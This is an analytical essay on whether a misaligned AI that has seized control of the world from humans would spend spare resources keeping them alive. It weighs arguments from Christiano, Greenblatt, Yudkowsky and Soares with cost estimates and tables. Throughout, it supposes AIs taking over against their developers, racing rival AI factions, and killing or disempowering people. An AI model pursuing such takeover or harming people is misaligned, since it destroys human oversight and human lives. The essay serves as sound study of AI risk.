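# Would an AI with no rivals left use its spare resources to keep humans alive?

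## The claim, the objection and what the words mean

A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Some researchers think that sufficiently capable misaligned AIs could take control of the world from people, and they disagree about what would happen to people afterwards. Part of the disagreement is about rivalry between AIs. On one view, an AI with no competitors left could spare resources for humans even if it cared about them only slightly, while AIs still struggling against one another could not, so people would fare better under one secure winner than among several contenders. Critics answer that having no rivals would make it easier for the winner to spare people but would not give it a reason to do so.

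Much of the published argument comes from four people. Eliezer Yudkowsky worked for decades on the dangers of superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human). *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recounts that he then turned to public communication because he had come to believe that research would be too little, too late. Nate Soares made the same turn and wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with him. Huntington's (2026) review of the book describes them as principals of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Paul Christiano belonged to OpenAI's safety team before he started a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, according to Futurism's *AI Caramba*. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned AI to kill everyone, while Christiano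 and Greenblatt think it may well not, though neither finds that reassuring.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt defines a takeover as AIs seizing effectively all the power of the civilisations that began on Earth, when those AIs are acting egregiously against their developers' intentions and no other group of humans controls them. He excludes cases where humans sell that power in deals the AIs largely honour, or where digital descendants of humans hold an appreciable share of it.

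The world after a takeover could look quite different depending on how many AIs hold power. A single system might run the power stations, factories, data centres and weapons, with nothing able to dislodge it. Or several AIs, or blocs of AIs, might have pushed humans aside and now be racing one another for energy and raw materials, each wary that another will pull ahead. In both cases humans cannot defend themselves, and the land, air and sunlight they live on have other uses. A contest between AIs can also end, either because one faction wins or because all of them settle. In the discussion under Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter compared competing AIs to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly and still dispossessed everyone else, and guessed that the AIs would eventually negotiate peace with one another.

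### The terms

When people in this debate write about what an AI wants or prefers, they mean the outcomes its behaviour steers towards and how much of one thing it would give up to get another. The argument does not depend on whether the AI feels anything.

A *hegemon* is a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group of AIs, whose control no human or rival AI can contest. The nearest established term is "singleton", which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, applied to any world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory. That term is broader, since it would include a democratic world republic. But it helps clarify "tightly coordinated", because a singleton can contain many kinds of agents with their own aims, provided that something at the top settles their conflicts. Ten AIs under an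 agreement that none of them can profitably break would therefore be a hegemon, while ten AIs under a truce that each is preparing to break would not.

*Security* means facing no live threat to one's control. An agent that has it can act as it likes without risking that control. Whether an agent is secure depends on who can reach it. Bostrom would not count a world government on Earth as a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations could reach it, and an AI that ruled only the Earth could likewise still face threats.

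*Slack* means resources that an agent can spend on something other than survival and competition without losing its position. For example, a household has slack if it has money left over after rent and food. The essay *another look at slack* defines the term more generally as the absence of binding constraints, and illustrates it with the quip about the law that forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. The law does not bind the rich, because they would sleep at home anyway.

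Security and slack are different, but they are easy to confuse because they usually occur together. A faction with an enormous lead may have resources to spare while rivals still threaten it, and a castaway alone on an island has no rivals but may need every waking hour to find food. The argument about hegemons rests on the assumption that a victorious AI would have both, which seems fair given how much energy and matter it would command.

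A *weak preference* is one for which an agent would give up only a tiny part of its resources, such as a billionth. Someone worth ten million pounds who would pay at most a penny to have the park benches painted green has a weak preference for green benches.

A *terminal preference* is a wish for something for its own sake, and an *instrumental preference* is a wish for something only because it helps to get something else. A nephew who visits his aunt because he enjoys her company has a terminal preference for the visits. If he visits only to inherit her house, his preference is instrumental, and he has no reason to keep visiting once she wills it to someone else.

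### The argument from slack

With those words in place, the case for expecting better treatment from a hegemon has five premises:

1. Keeping humans alive costs an AI something.
2. A faction in a contest with other AIs cannot afford that cost.
3. A secure winner can afford it.
4. The winner has at least a weak preference that humans survive.
5. An agent that has both the means and the preference acts on the preference.

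Therefore humans fare better under a secure winner than among competing factions.

The premises are very different kinds of claims. The premise that sparing humans takes resources is about physics and engineering. An AI that has to keep the planet habitable, or at least keep some shelters running, builds a little more slowly than one that doesn't. The loss is probably a tiny share of what the AI stands to gain, but it is more than zero.

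In the premise about contests, "cannot afford" is shorthand for a claim about strategy. A faction could always choose to spare humans and accept the consequences. The claim is that falling slightly behind may lose it far more than the resources it uses to spare them, because its rivals take what it was too slow to take. Bostrom similarly notes that arms races consume resources even when they never lead to war, and he cites a model by Robin Hanson in which a race to colonise space, with no singleton to restrain it, burns up the resources at stake. Under that sort of pressure, every contender uses its spare resources to keep up.

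The claim that a secure winner can spare the resources to keep humans alive is almost true by definition. If nobody can exploit the winner's use of a small amount of resources, the winner loses only that amount.

The last two premises concern what the AI wants after training and later development, and whether such a slight wish would ever lead it to act. The second is less obvious than it sounds, because many people would mildly prefer to buy recycled paper but have never done so.

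Some simple algebra separates the part that security plays from the rest. Measure everything as a share of the AI's resources. Let *c* be the direct cost of keeping humans alive, *r* the further loss the AI would suffer because rivals gain on it while it bears that cost, and *v* the most it would give up for human survival. An AI that acts on its preferences spares humans when

*v* > *c* + *r*

For a hegemon, *r* is zero. In an invented example, measured in billionths, *c* is 1, *r* is 1,000 during a contest, and *v* is 5. The faction lets humans die during the contest, because 5 is less than 1,001, but keeps them alive if it wins, because 5 is more than 1. If *v* were half a billionth, humans would die in both cases, and if it were 2,000 billionths, they would live in both. So security changes the outcome only for an AI whose concern, *v*, is between *c* and *c* + *r*. The argument is about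 these AIs, which care enough to spare humans in peacetime but not in a war.

The calculation also assumes that *v* is the same before and after the victory, which the five premises don't state. That is reasonable for a terminal preference but much less so for an instrumental one, since a faction might be keeping humans only because they are useful against its rivals.

The other assumption is about the number of factions. Only one *v* counts in a world with a hegemon, but several count in a world with several factions, and one unusually caring faction might protect humans at a real sacrifice to itself if it were strong enough. Bostrom's complaint about a bad singleton, that "all the eggs are in one basket", applies here. So even if all five premises are true, the comparison with a world of factions also requires that no faction would both care a great deal and be able to act on it.

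The argument also applies only after one AI has won. Fighting between AIs, or between AIs and humans, could kill a great many people before any side is secure, and the winner's spare resources would come too late to save them.

### The objection

Security sets *r* to zero but doesn't change *v*. The claim that a secure winner is able to spare humans therefore removes an obstacle, but the conclusion still depends on the winner preferring human survival and acting on that preference. Security is not evidence for either.

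Yudkowsky made the general point in a 2024 thread, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, with the analogy of a billionaire who could easily hand over a trivial sum and does not. He was answering a cruder claim, that AIs would leave the Earth alone simply because the Solar System is large, which includes no premise about what the AI wants. The argument from slack does include a premise about the winner's wishes, so the thread does not refute it. The thread does show that we can't infer that a hegemon is likely to be generous from the size of its surplus alone.

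Yudkowsky and Soares reason in the same way about a world with many AIs. In the online supplement to their book, under the heading *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, they write that a thousand AIs with a thousand strange aims are no help to humans unless some of them specifically want flourishing people to stick around. Anyone who accepts this about many AIs should accept it about one. The number of AIs in charge affects how many resources sparing humans would take, but the willingness to use resources that way has to come from something else.

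A defender of the argument from slack can grant all of this, because the argument requires only that security lets a little existing kindness take effect, not that security produces kindness. But confidence that the winner is secure does not justify confidence that humans will survive. If, purely for illustration, the winner has an even chance of holding the weak preference for keeping humans alive, and an even chance of acting on it if it does, then humans have one chance in four of surviving, and making the winner more secure does not improve those odds.

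The objection also has a limit, because a weaker form of the comparison still holds. If *v* stays the same whoever wins, and no faction cares enough about humans to use the resources needed to keep them alive during a war, then removing rivals either helps humans or makes no difference to them. Whether it helps depends on how likely *v* is to exceed *c*, which is a question about AI minds that we can't answer by reasoning about power.

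### Alive, well, and with a say

"Fare better" could mean at least three things that people often fail to distinguish. Humans might be alive, they might be alive and have lives they would call good, or they might also keep some real power over what happens to the world and everything beyond it.

An AI could keep humans alive and still treat them badly. Greenblatt points out in the Redwood Research notes that an AI with a very slight wish to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while it housed people in a shelter. People also disagree about what counts as staying alive. Greenblatt counts it as death when an AI alters people so drastically, without their informed consent, that they become someone else, but not when people agree to become uploads, which are working digital copies of their minds. Soares, replying to Christiano under *But why would the AI kill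 us?*, refused to count an "optimized" facsimile of humanity as humanity surviving.

The premise about the winner's preference covers only survival. The conclusion that people would live well requires a further premise, that the AI also has a preference about how they live. In their supplement's answer to the question *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares insist on this difference between caring slightly about humans and treating them well.

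Hardly anyone disputes that humans would lose their say over the future. This nearly follows from the definitions, since nobody can contest a hegemon's control, and humans would have whatever freedom it chose to allow and no way to keep it. Greenblatt writes that a takeover without extinction would still leave humans disempowered and would probably make the future much less good. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a cosmic-scale tragedy for humanity to end up in a "terrarium" when it could have filled the stars. Christiano, in the same exchange with Soares, said that he cares a lot about humanity building an excellent and flourishing civilisation, and "not just whether we literally die".

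They differ over how much weight survival should carry compared with control of the distant galaxies. Another commenter in that exchange told Soares that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls those galaxies. The commenter argued that predicting near-certain death would mislead them if the likelier result was a small, powerless, living humanity. Soares did not accept that his warnings were misleading. He also doubted that most people really have these priorities. He wrote that many people profess them when asked, but guessed that on reflection they would realise they were mistaken.

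## What it costs to keep humans alive, with rivals and without

An AI that has no rivals and is in no hurry would probably give up less than a billionth of what it could eventually own by keeping humans alive. If it had an equal rival nearby, it could lose a third by doing so. This difference is the strongest support for the argument from slack.

### Sunlight, food and guards

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement that physicists call a Dyson sphere. Earth would go dark unless the AI left a gap. Geometry gives the size of the gap. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of area π*R*², where *R* is Earth's radius. At Earth's distance *d*, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². So Earth's share of the light is

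π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = (*R*/*d*)² ÷ 4

With *R* at 6.4 million metres and *d* at 150 billion metres, Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, a little under half a billionth. Yudkowsky uses the same figure in his MIRI thread *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*.

The figure assumes that the AI keeps the gap moving with Earth, folding collectors or turning them aside as Earth passes behind them and then returning them to use. If the collectors couldn't move this way, the AI would have to leave a permanent empty band all the way around the Sun. The band would take up *R*/*d* of the sphere, or about one part in 23,000, which is nearly a hundred thousand times as much as the moving gap.

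Yudkowsky notes that a person runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people run on 800 gigawatts. Earth receives about 170 million gigawatts of sunlight, roughly 200,000 times as much. Turning light into food wastes most of the energy, but even if only a thousandth of the light ended up as food, feeding everyone would take about half a per cent of what reaches the planet. An AI that only wanted to keep people alive could therefore do so with much less than all of Earth's sunlight.

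Half a billionth is a share of the Sun's output alone, and an AI that left the Solar System would have many more stars. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a civilisation starting now could still affect about 20 billion galaxies. If a typical galaxy has a hundred billion stars, the Sun is one star in 2 × 10²¹. The AI would then give up very little by leaving humanity the entire Solar System, at least if it had already got everything else.

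An AI that spared humans would also have to watch them, since they could try to build another AI to overthrow it. Christiano, in his exchange with Soares under *But why would the AI kill us?*, estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion by spending much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant added that several superintelligent guards for every living person would use little energy compared with people's own bodies. That seems right for an AI with a mature industry, but less obviously right in the weeks just after a takeover, when the AI may have few robots and people still have weapons.

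### The cost of going slower

Christiano estimated that keeping humans alive would take, in total, between a billionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources. For scale, a trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. He and Greenblatt agree that most of the loss comes from delay, because an AI that has to keep people alive can't expand quite as fast as it otherwise could.

The reason is mostly heat. All industry gives off heat, and a planet can only lose heat by radiating it into space. The power a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so an extra 1% of heat warms Earth by about a quarter of a per cent, or 0.7 degrees. An industry that gave off 1% as much heat as the sunlight reaching Earth would use around a hundred times as much energy as humanity uses today. Starting from today's level, an industry that doubled every month would get there in seven months.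 Four doublings later the planet would be heading for about 10 degrees of warming, and after four more the oceans would eventually boil. Long before that, an AI that wanted to keep Earth habitable would have to stop adding factories there and expand in space instead, where growth might be slower at first.

Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research notes, thought it would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. Christiano said that views like those of Yudkowsky and Soares would suggest only hours or days, which he found implausible. These are all guesses about industries that nobody has built, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on which one is right.

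That is because an AI with no rivals loses very little by waiting a year. The space between distant galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so every year some galaxies move permanently out of reach of anything launched from here. Ord calculates that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year. Waiting a million years would lose 0.02% of it, and waiting a billion years about 20%. At this rate, a month's delay loses one part in 60 billion. Christiano's upper figure, a billionth, equals the loss from a five-year delay, and his lower one, a trillionth, equals the loss from a delay of about two days.

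In absolute terms, Ord puts the loss from a year's delay at three galaxies, so a month's delay would lose a quarter of a galaxy, or about three stars for every person now alive. Whether an AI would accept that loss to keep humans alive depends on whether its concern for them grows with its wealth.

These numbers hold only under the standard model of cosmology. Ord warns that the limits may not apply if the expansion of space isn't accelerating. Delay also causes a loss of similar size that doesn't depend on cosmology, because stars burn fuel whether or not anyone collects their light. The Sun has about 5 billion years left, so a year of uncollected sunlight wastes about one part in 5 billion of what remains.

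An AI might also want to delay leaving for its own reasons. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worth it if it raised the chance of success by even one part in 5 billion, or increased the spacecraft's speed by as much. An AI that took a year to check its designs before leaving would give up almost nothing extra by keeping people alive during that year.

The resources needed also depend on what the AI preserves. Greenblatt ranks three options in the Redwood Research notes. Preserving Earth without catastrophic environmental damage would take the most, though still probably less than a billionth of available resources. Keeping people physically alive in shelters would take less. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth or less. Uploads don't need air or a mild climate, so the AI would have little reason to slow down once it had made the copies.

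These estimates all assume that the AI is patient. Greenblatt makes an exception for an AI that would lose much more than one part in a million of the value of its future from a month's delay. An AI that valued things just 1% less for each year of waiting would lose about one part in 1,200, which is 50 million times the cosmological loss. To stay under one in a million, it would have to discount the future by less than about 0.0012% a year, and humans discount far more steeply than that. Greenblatt replies that an impatient AI would be less interested in taking over, since much of the reward would come too late to matter to it, and more willing to accept a deal from humans.

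### A rival next door

Now suppose that two factions of AIs have pushed humans aside and are equally strong. Each doubles its industry every *T* months. One of them stops expanding for a month so as not to cook the planet, and the other carries on. The faction that paused then has

2^(−1/*T*)

times the industry of its rival. After the pause both grow at the same rate again, so the gap never closes unless the rival pauses too.

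| Time to double, *T* | Size relative to the rival after the pause | Share of the two factions' industry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.50 | 33% |
| 3 months | 0.79 | 44% |
| 12 months | 0.94 | 49% |

If the factions eventually divide everything in proportion to their industry, the one that paused ends up with a third rather than a half when *T* is one month, losing a third of its expected share. When *T* is a year, it loses about 3%. A hegemon that paused for the same month would lose one part in 60 billion. In the earlier inequality, *c* is tiny in every case, and *r* ranges from a few per cent to a third. An AI would have to care about humans a great deal to accept a loss as large as *r*.

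Assuming that factions divide resources in proportion to their size is fairly lenient toward the smaller one. If they fight instead and the larger one always wins, a faction 6% smaller than its rival loses everything. Deterrence would reduce this risk, because a faction that can ruin its enemy may be safe even when it is somewhat smaller.

Christiano thought that conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He argued that going a few days faster gains society as a whole almost nothing but can give one side a much larger share. With a doubling time of one month, a two-day head start makes a faction nearly 5% larger than its rival. Soares answered that he didn't particularly expect long fights over resources. He suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it is for one AI to get a decisive lead, which matters because a quick lead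 leaves less time for conflict between AIs to kill people.

Greenblatt's exception for rivalry has two conditions. Several AIs must be in a massive industrial race that for some reason they can't coordinate to slow, and keeping humans alive must take a substantial fraction of any one AI's resources. The table gives an idea of when the second condition holds. If industry doubles every month, a month's pause easily meets it. If industry doubles every year, a 3% loss is arguably not substantial, and a faction with a strong concern for humans might accept it.

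A faction might be able to keep people alive in shelters while it continued to expand, but early in the race even that would take a significant share of its resources. Humanity uses about 18,000 gigawatts of energy today. Human bodies run on 800 gigawatts, about 4% of that total, before counting losses in growing food. If total energy use doubled ten times, the same 800 gigawatts would be roughly one part in 20,000. The share needed to keep people alive falls as the AIs' industry grows, so it is largest at the start of the race, when a faction can least spare anything.

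Saving only a few people would take little power from the beginning. Ten thousand people need one megawatt for their bodies. Even if their shelter, farms and heating took a thousand times that, one large power station would be enough. So a race between AIs could kill nearly everyone without wiping out the species. Greenblatt separates these outcomes in the Redwood Research notes. He guesses that if AI takes over, about half of the people now living would die in expectation, from all causes, and that the chance of literal extinction is around 25%.

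### Losing the means and losing the wish

Rivalry could stop AIs from keeping humans alive in two ways. A faction might want to keep humans alive but lack the resources to do it. That shortage ends when the contest ends, provided that some humans are still alive. Over a longer contest, selection could remove the preference itself, because the factions that spend resources on humans might shrink and vanish, or change, until none of the survivors has it. Selection is worse for the argument from slack, because the winner may have ample spare resources and no wish to use any of them for people.

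Both ideas predate the current debate about AI takeover. Bostrom (2004), in *The future of human evolution*, described scenarios in which unchecked evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. He argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changed which traits succeed. Robin Hanson (2008) imagined our descendants in space, some eager to strip their surroundings as fast as possible and others content to disturb very little. He wrote that the mix would depend on how strongly they coordinated during a crucial era. Where creatures coordinate only locally, as in nature, competition decides which strategies spread.

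Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game* quotes Hanson's prediction that if our distant descendants are as free to multiply as to choose where to live, most of them will live near subsistence. He explained that wealth per person has been rising lately only because income has grown faster than population. AIs can copy themselves far faster than people can have children, so their spare resources could disappear sooner. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson wrote that the longer a species has a persistent disadvantage against a rival, the less likely it is to survive that rival.

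But a "persistent disadvantage" can be large or small, and the size matters. Christiano claimed that the selection pressure against small amounts of kindness is roughly trivial, and some arithmetic supports him. Suppose one line of AIs diverts a share *s* of its growth to looking after humans and a rival line diverts nothing. After the rival has doubled *n* times, the kinder line is 2^(−*sn*) times as large. Growth can't continue forever, and going from the energy that humanity uses today to the output of every star in Ord's 20 billion galaxies takes only about 115 doublings. Over 115 doublings, a line that diverts a millionth of its growth ends up less than one part in 10,000 smaller than its rival. At 1% it ends up less than half the rival's size, and at 10% it is about 3,000 times smaller.

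This is consistent with the example of the two factions, where sparing people for one month meant giving up a third of everything. That loss was large however little the faction cared about people, so a faction with only a weak preference for sparing them wouldn't accept it. During the war it would behave exactly like a rival that doesn't care at all, so selection wouldn't remove its preference. The factions that lose out are those that care enough to accept the loss. A contest between AIs should therefore weed out strong concern for humans and leave weak concern more or less alone. A hegemon that came out of such a contest would be unlikely to be very kind, but it could still be slightly kind.

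Training during a war could remove an AI's weak concern for humans. Christiano agreed that if developers train an AI for long enough on cases where kindness is a significant liability, it will eventually stop being kind. Factions at war would presumably keep training their systems, including on what to do about humans in the way. An AI that had learned thousands of times to ignore them might not care about humans once the war ended. Whether weak concern survives a long war therefore depends on how the factions improve themselves, which nobody knows.

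Scott Alexander writes in *Studies On Slack* (2020) that a species evolves something like an eye fastest under moderate competition. With no competition at all, a few individuals might drift into having eyes, but the trait wouldn't spread. He calls the complete absence of competition "Slack", a term he credits to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, and it is a more extreme condition than having spare resources. If minds are anything like animals here, a hegemon's security would protect whatever kindness it already had but wouldn't strengthen it.

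### Carrying values across the universe

Selection might still act slowly after the AIs have left Earth. Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, argued that it would have little effect. He imagined two civilisations that start colonising space at the same time. One wants to fill the universe with happy lives, and the other wants only to spread as fast as possible. The first can copy its rival's strategy and race to the furthest reachable galaxies, then turn to creating happy lives when there is nothing left to race for.

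In the meantime, a probe only has to carry instructions. Shulman reckoned that the extra instructions might add a billionth to its data. Because data is a small part of a probe's mass, he thought they might slow it by only a trillionth, which would leave it a hundredth of a light year behind after a journey of 10 billion light years. The reachable universe is finite, so the difference can't compound forever. He also expected redundant copies and error-correcting codes to keep the instructions from mutating as genes do. The plan requires a lot of patience, which he thought would be easier to build into a probe than to find in a person.

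Critics reply that carrying the instructions takes fewer resources than making sure successors follow them. A growing AI has to keep building successors, and if it cares what they want, it has to check them. It may also hesitate to make copies that it can't monitor, or to try a new design that might turn out to have different aims. An AI that is happy for any of its successors to have power can skip most of this. Similarly, countries have often lost control of their colonies, but some of those colonies became very powerful, so founding them recklessly spread a country's influence even where it didn't keep its rule.

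This is a stronger objection to Shulman than a heavier probe would be, because checking might take much more than a trillionth of an AI's resources. If it slowed growth by even 1%, then by the arithmetic above the careful AI would end up less than half the size of the careless one. The slowdown might be far less than 1%, especially if AIs learn to read and verify one another's code. Every AI with fixed aims would also face the same disadvantage, whether it wants happy people or paperclips. That would still be bad for humans, because AIs' concern for them could easily disappear if no AI bothered to preserve it.

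How much selection matters also depends on the stage. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, accepted in an exchange with Christiano that supporting humans takes a tiny amount of resources in the long run. But he disagreed about the early stage, when many AIs are growing at once. He thought short-sighted agents that only gather power could then quickly outcompete the rest, because the rest would have failed to strike a bargain to stop them.

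### What can wait and what can't

Shulman's strategy depends on an AI postponing its aims until it has beaten its rivals, and most aims can wait. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible loses almost nothing by building weapons for ten years and making paperclips after it wins, because the iron will still be there. Competition therefore needn't eliminate most preferences, even those that take a lot of resources to satisfy.

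Of the things an AI might want, sparing people now alive is one of the few that it has to spend resources on during a war, when they are scarcest. If a faction lets those people die in the third month, it can't spare them in the tenth year. It could make new humans afterwards from stored DNA, but they would be different people.

An AI could get round this by storing people. A faction might scan everyone's brain at the start of the war, let the bodies die and run the scans as uploads once it was secure. Stored data needs no food or habitable climate, so this would take fewer resources than any other way of preserving people through the war. The scanning itself might take a lot of resources, though, because the faction would have to reach eight billion people with very precise equipment at a time when days count. A faction in a hurry might scan a few thousand and stop. Scanning people against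 their will would also usually count as killing them, on Greenblatt's definition. The faction could instead freeze people and revive them later, but nobody knows how to do that yet.

### Whether treaties would restore slack

In the two-faction example, the pause was ruinous only because one side paused alone. If both had paused for the month, their relative size wouldn't have changed, and each would have lost one part in 60 billion. A treaty to slow down together would therefore reduce each side's loss to what a hegemon would lose by pausing, even if neither side won.

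A treaty limiting expansion would be easier to enforce because a large industry is hard to hide, since its waste heat shows up as infrared light. If industry doubles every month, a side caught cheating after two days has gained about 5%, which the other side could cancel by expanding for two days itself. A side that cheats unnoticed for a month doubles its relative size. The treaty therefore needs inspections every few days, which seems feasible for machines. Trusting the other side's successors may be harder, because an AI that signs today could be running different software next week. A faction that expects to win outright also has little reason to sign.

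The treaty would also have to protect humans, whether or not that was its purpose. Factions that only wanted to avoid a ruinous race might agree to divide the Solar System without giving anyone a reason to keep Earth habitable. But one faction that cared slightly about humans would be enough to change this, because it could compensate the others for their share of the delay, and they would want very little. With ten equal factions, covering a month's delay for all ten would take one six-billionth of that faction's resources.

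If that kind of bargaining works, several factions might be safer for humans than a single winner. For example, if each AI had an even chance of caring slightly about people, a single winner would have a 50% chance of caring, while the chance that at least one of five factions cared would be 97%. The real gain would be smaller, because AIs trained in similar ways would probably care or not care for the same reasons. A faction could also want something incompatible with people, such as turning Earth in particular into a giant data centre, which Christiano lists among the possible dangers, and it would then bid against any faction that wanted to keep people alive.

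This weakens the original comparison between one winner and many contenders. AIs bound by a firm enough treaty already count as a hegemon. Greenblatt's exception applies only to AIs that fail to coordinate, and Hanson also made the outcome depend on coordination. In these arguments, an uncontrolled race endangers humans, and either a single victor or a good treaty would end it.

### How secure a hegemon could be

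The argument from slack requires *r* to be small enough that a slight preference can still outweigh what the hegemon gives up, but it doesn't require the hegemon to be completely secure. Perhaps no hegemon ever would be, since it would still have to worry about its own successors, factions inside it, and aliens.

Aliens would add very little to what the hegemon gives up by keeping humans alive. Nobody has found any, but suppose that a civilisation 2 billion light years away is expanding towards us at nearly the speed of light while our hegemon expands towards it. They would meet about a billion light years out, ignoring the expansion of space. If the hegemon leaves a month late, the meeting point moves half a light month closer to Earth. Even with neighbours like this on every side, the hegemon would lose only about one part in 8 billion of its territory. The neighbouring faction was so dangerous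 because it could turn a month's head start into twice the industry, which a distant rival can't do because the speed of travel limits both sides.

Distance makes it hard for the hegemon to control its own outposts, however. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so the hegemon would wait about 5 million years to learn whether an outpost there had obeyed a command. Ord discusses this problem for any civilisation that spreads so far. Its outposts would have to keep their goals in harmony while wars and ideologies could still spread between them, and over billions of years their values might drift until something very different had replaced the original civilisation. After about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have cut neighbouring groups of galaxies off from one another, so no group will be able to threaten or help another.

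A distant rebellion would happen long after the first month's delay, so it wouldn't give the AI a reason to avoid that delay. Successors on Earth are more worrying, because a hegemon that keeps redesigning itself could create its own rival in a few weeks. If it takes that danger seriously, it has a reason to go slowly and check each new design, and keeping people alive during those checks adds little or no further delay. If it doesn't, its concern for humans may not last. Every later version of the AI would also have to keep leaving the gap in the collectors and guarding the people on the other side of it. By then that would take almost none of its resources, so people would have more to fear from a change in what the AI wants than from any shortage.

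## Caring about humans as an end or as a means

Yudkowsky argued in *The Sun is big*, a Twitter thread from September 2024, that an AI's having plenty of resources is no reason to expect it to leave Earth its sunlight. He compared the AI to Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury-goods group LVMH and had about $170 billion at the time. If Arnault gave away the same share of his fortune as Earth receives of the Sun's light, he would give away $77.18. He could send that sum to any stranger who asked without noticing the loss, but he doesn't because he doesn't want to.

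No rival would overtake Arnault if he gave away $77, so *r* is zero for him, and *c* is under half a billionth of his wealth. He lacks only *v*. Yudkowsky wrote that Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted to, and that almost everything depends on the "if he wanted to." Giving money away at random wouldn't help the stranger much either, because Arnault would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

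The comparison shows that the size of the Solar System isn't enough to keep humans safe. Yudkowsky added that if someone did make an AI care, the Solar System wouldn't need to be large, since people's bodies run on so little power. That is true of an AI that cares a lot, but not of one with only a weak preference for keeping people alive. If the light falling on Earth were all the energy there was, people's bodies would need about one part in 200,000 of it, and an AI willing to give up only a billionth would let them die. The same amount of power is about two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's whole output, which is far less than a billionth. A larger surplus therefore reduces how much an AI has to care about humans to keep them alive, though it doesn't make the AI care.

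The comparison therefore doesn't cover an AI that cares about humans slightly. In the discussion under *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free*, one participant described the hope that AIs would gain nothing from murdering people, would care a tiny bit about being nice, and might leave humanity a trillionth of the universe's resources. Several readers of the copy of Yudkowsky's thread on LessWrong, a discussion forum, complained that he had ignored this stronger position. They also pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77, so anyone who guessed that he would spare something for others would have been right. But he gave it to causes he chose, such as the rebuilding of Notre-Dame.

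Another reader objected that humans would only be asking to keep what they already have, not for a gift. This does distinguish them from a stranger asking for money. Arnault never has to decide anything about most strangers, but an AI that takes over the world can't avoid affecting the people in it, so even a faint preference about them would matter, though the AI would still need to have one.

### What a faction could use humans for

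An AI could also keep people alive because it needed them, even if it didn't care about them. Soon after a takeover, people might still be running the power stations, mines and chip factories that the AI depended on, and it would need their labour until machines could do the same work. An AI that still relied on human engineers for its electricity wouldn't be a hegemon, because the engineers could switch it off.

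People's knowledge would also stop being useful. Skilled workers know many things they have never written down, and a faction in a hurry might find it quicker to ask them than to rediscover those things itself. A secure AI has time to rediscover them, and it only needs to learn each fact once. It might stay curious about humans as a species, but in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares predict horrible results if an AI finds humans fascinating or values them as historical relics. An AI that wanted to study people could also keep only a few thousand, or simulate them.

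Humans might be useful allies in a war between AIs, since they hold territory and could sabotage a rival's data centres. They might also be bargaining chips. If one faction cared about people, the others could threaten to kill them, or offer to keep them safe, in exchange for concessions. An AI with no rivals left would have no use for humans in either role, unless it expected to deal with distant civilisations or with whoever might be running it in a simulation.

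One of the LessWrong commenters argued that AIs might prefer trade to violence. An AI that wanted to kill people for their atoms would have to fight them and break the laws that protect them, and other AIs might stop trusting it. The gain would be small because similar raw materials are plentiful elsewhere, so even small losses could outweigh it. The commenter compared this with the United States, which could easily occupy Costa Rica but would lose more than it gained.

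This argument seems serious for a world where many AIs live under common laws, which is the world the commenter had in mind. It is much weaker for a hegemon, which has no other AIs to alarm and makes the laws itself. Others in the same discussion thought that an AI with good enough nanotechnology could kill everyone using almost no resources. The atoms in people's bodies would be the smallest part of its gain, since it could also take Earth's sunlight and would not have to delay its expansion to keep the planet cool.

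### Why a faction might kill humans

Security weakens most of the reasons to kill people too. During a takeover, people are obstacles because they guard the data centres and can cut the power. Afterwards they might revolt or build another superintelligence, which could be a more dangerous opponent than any human army. A hegemon has little to fear from any of this, because by definition no human can contest its control. Christiano estimated that keeping it that way would take much less than a trillionth of its resources.

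A faction might become secure by killing everyone who could threaten it. Its reasons for killing people would then disappear only after no one was left to benefit.

An AI with no rivals left would still have one reason to kill people. They need land, sunlight and mild temperatures, and the AI could use Earth differently if it didn't have to provide them.

| Reason | During a contest | Once one AI is secure |
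|---|---|---|
| To spare: labour | Strong until machines can replace people | Gone |
| To spare: knowledge | Useful when time is short | Mostly gone |
| To spare: allies | Useful | Gone |
| To spare: bargaining chips | Useful if a rival cares about people | Gone, unless distant agents or simulators matter to the AI |
| To spare: reputation and the cost of a fight | Can be significant | Almost gone |
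| To kill: obstacles to takeover | Strong | Gone |
| To kill: danger of revolt | Strong | Reduced to the resources needed for guards |
| To kill: could build a rival AI | Strong | Reduced to the resources needed for guards |
| To kill: use of land, sunlight and cool air | Strong, because rivals gain from any delay | Under a billionth of the AI's resources, but more than zero |

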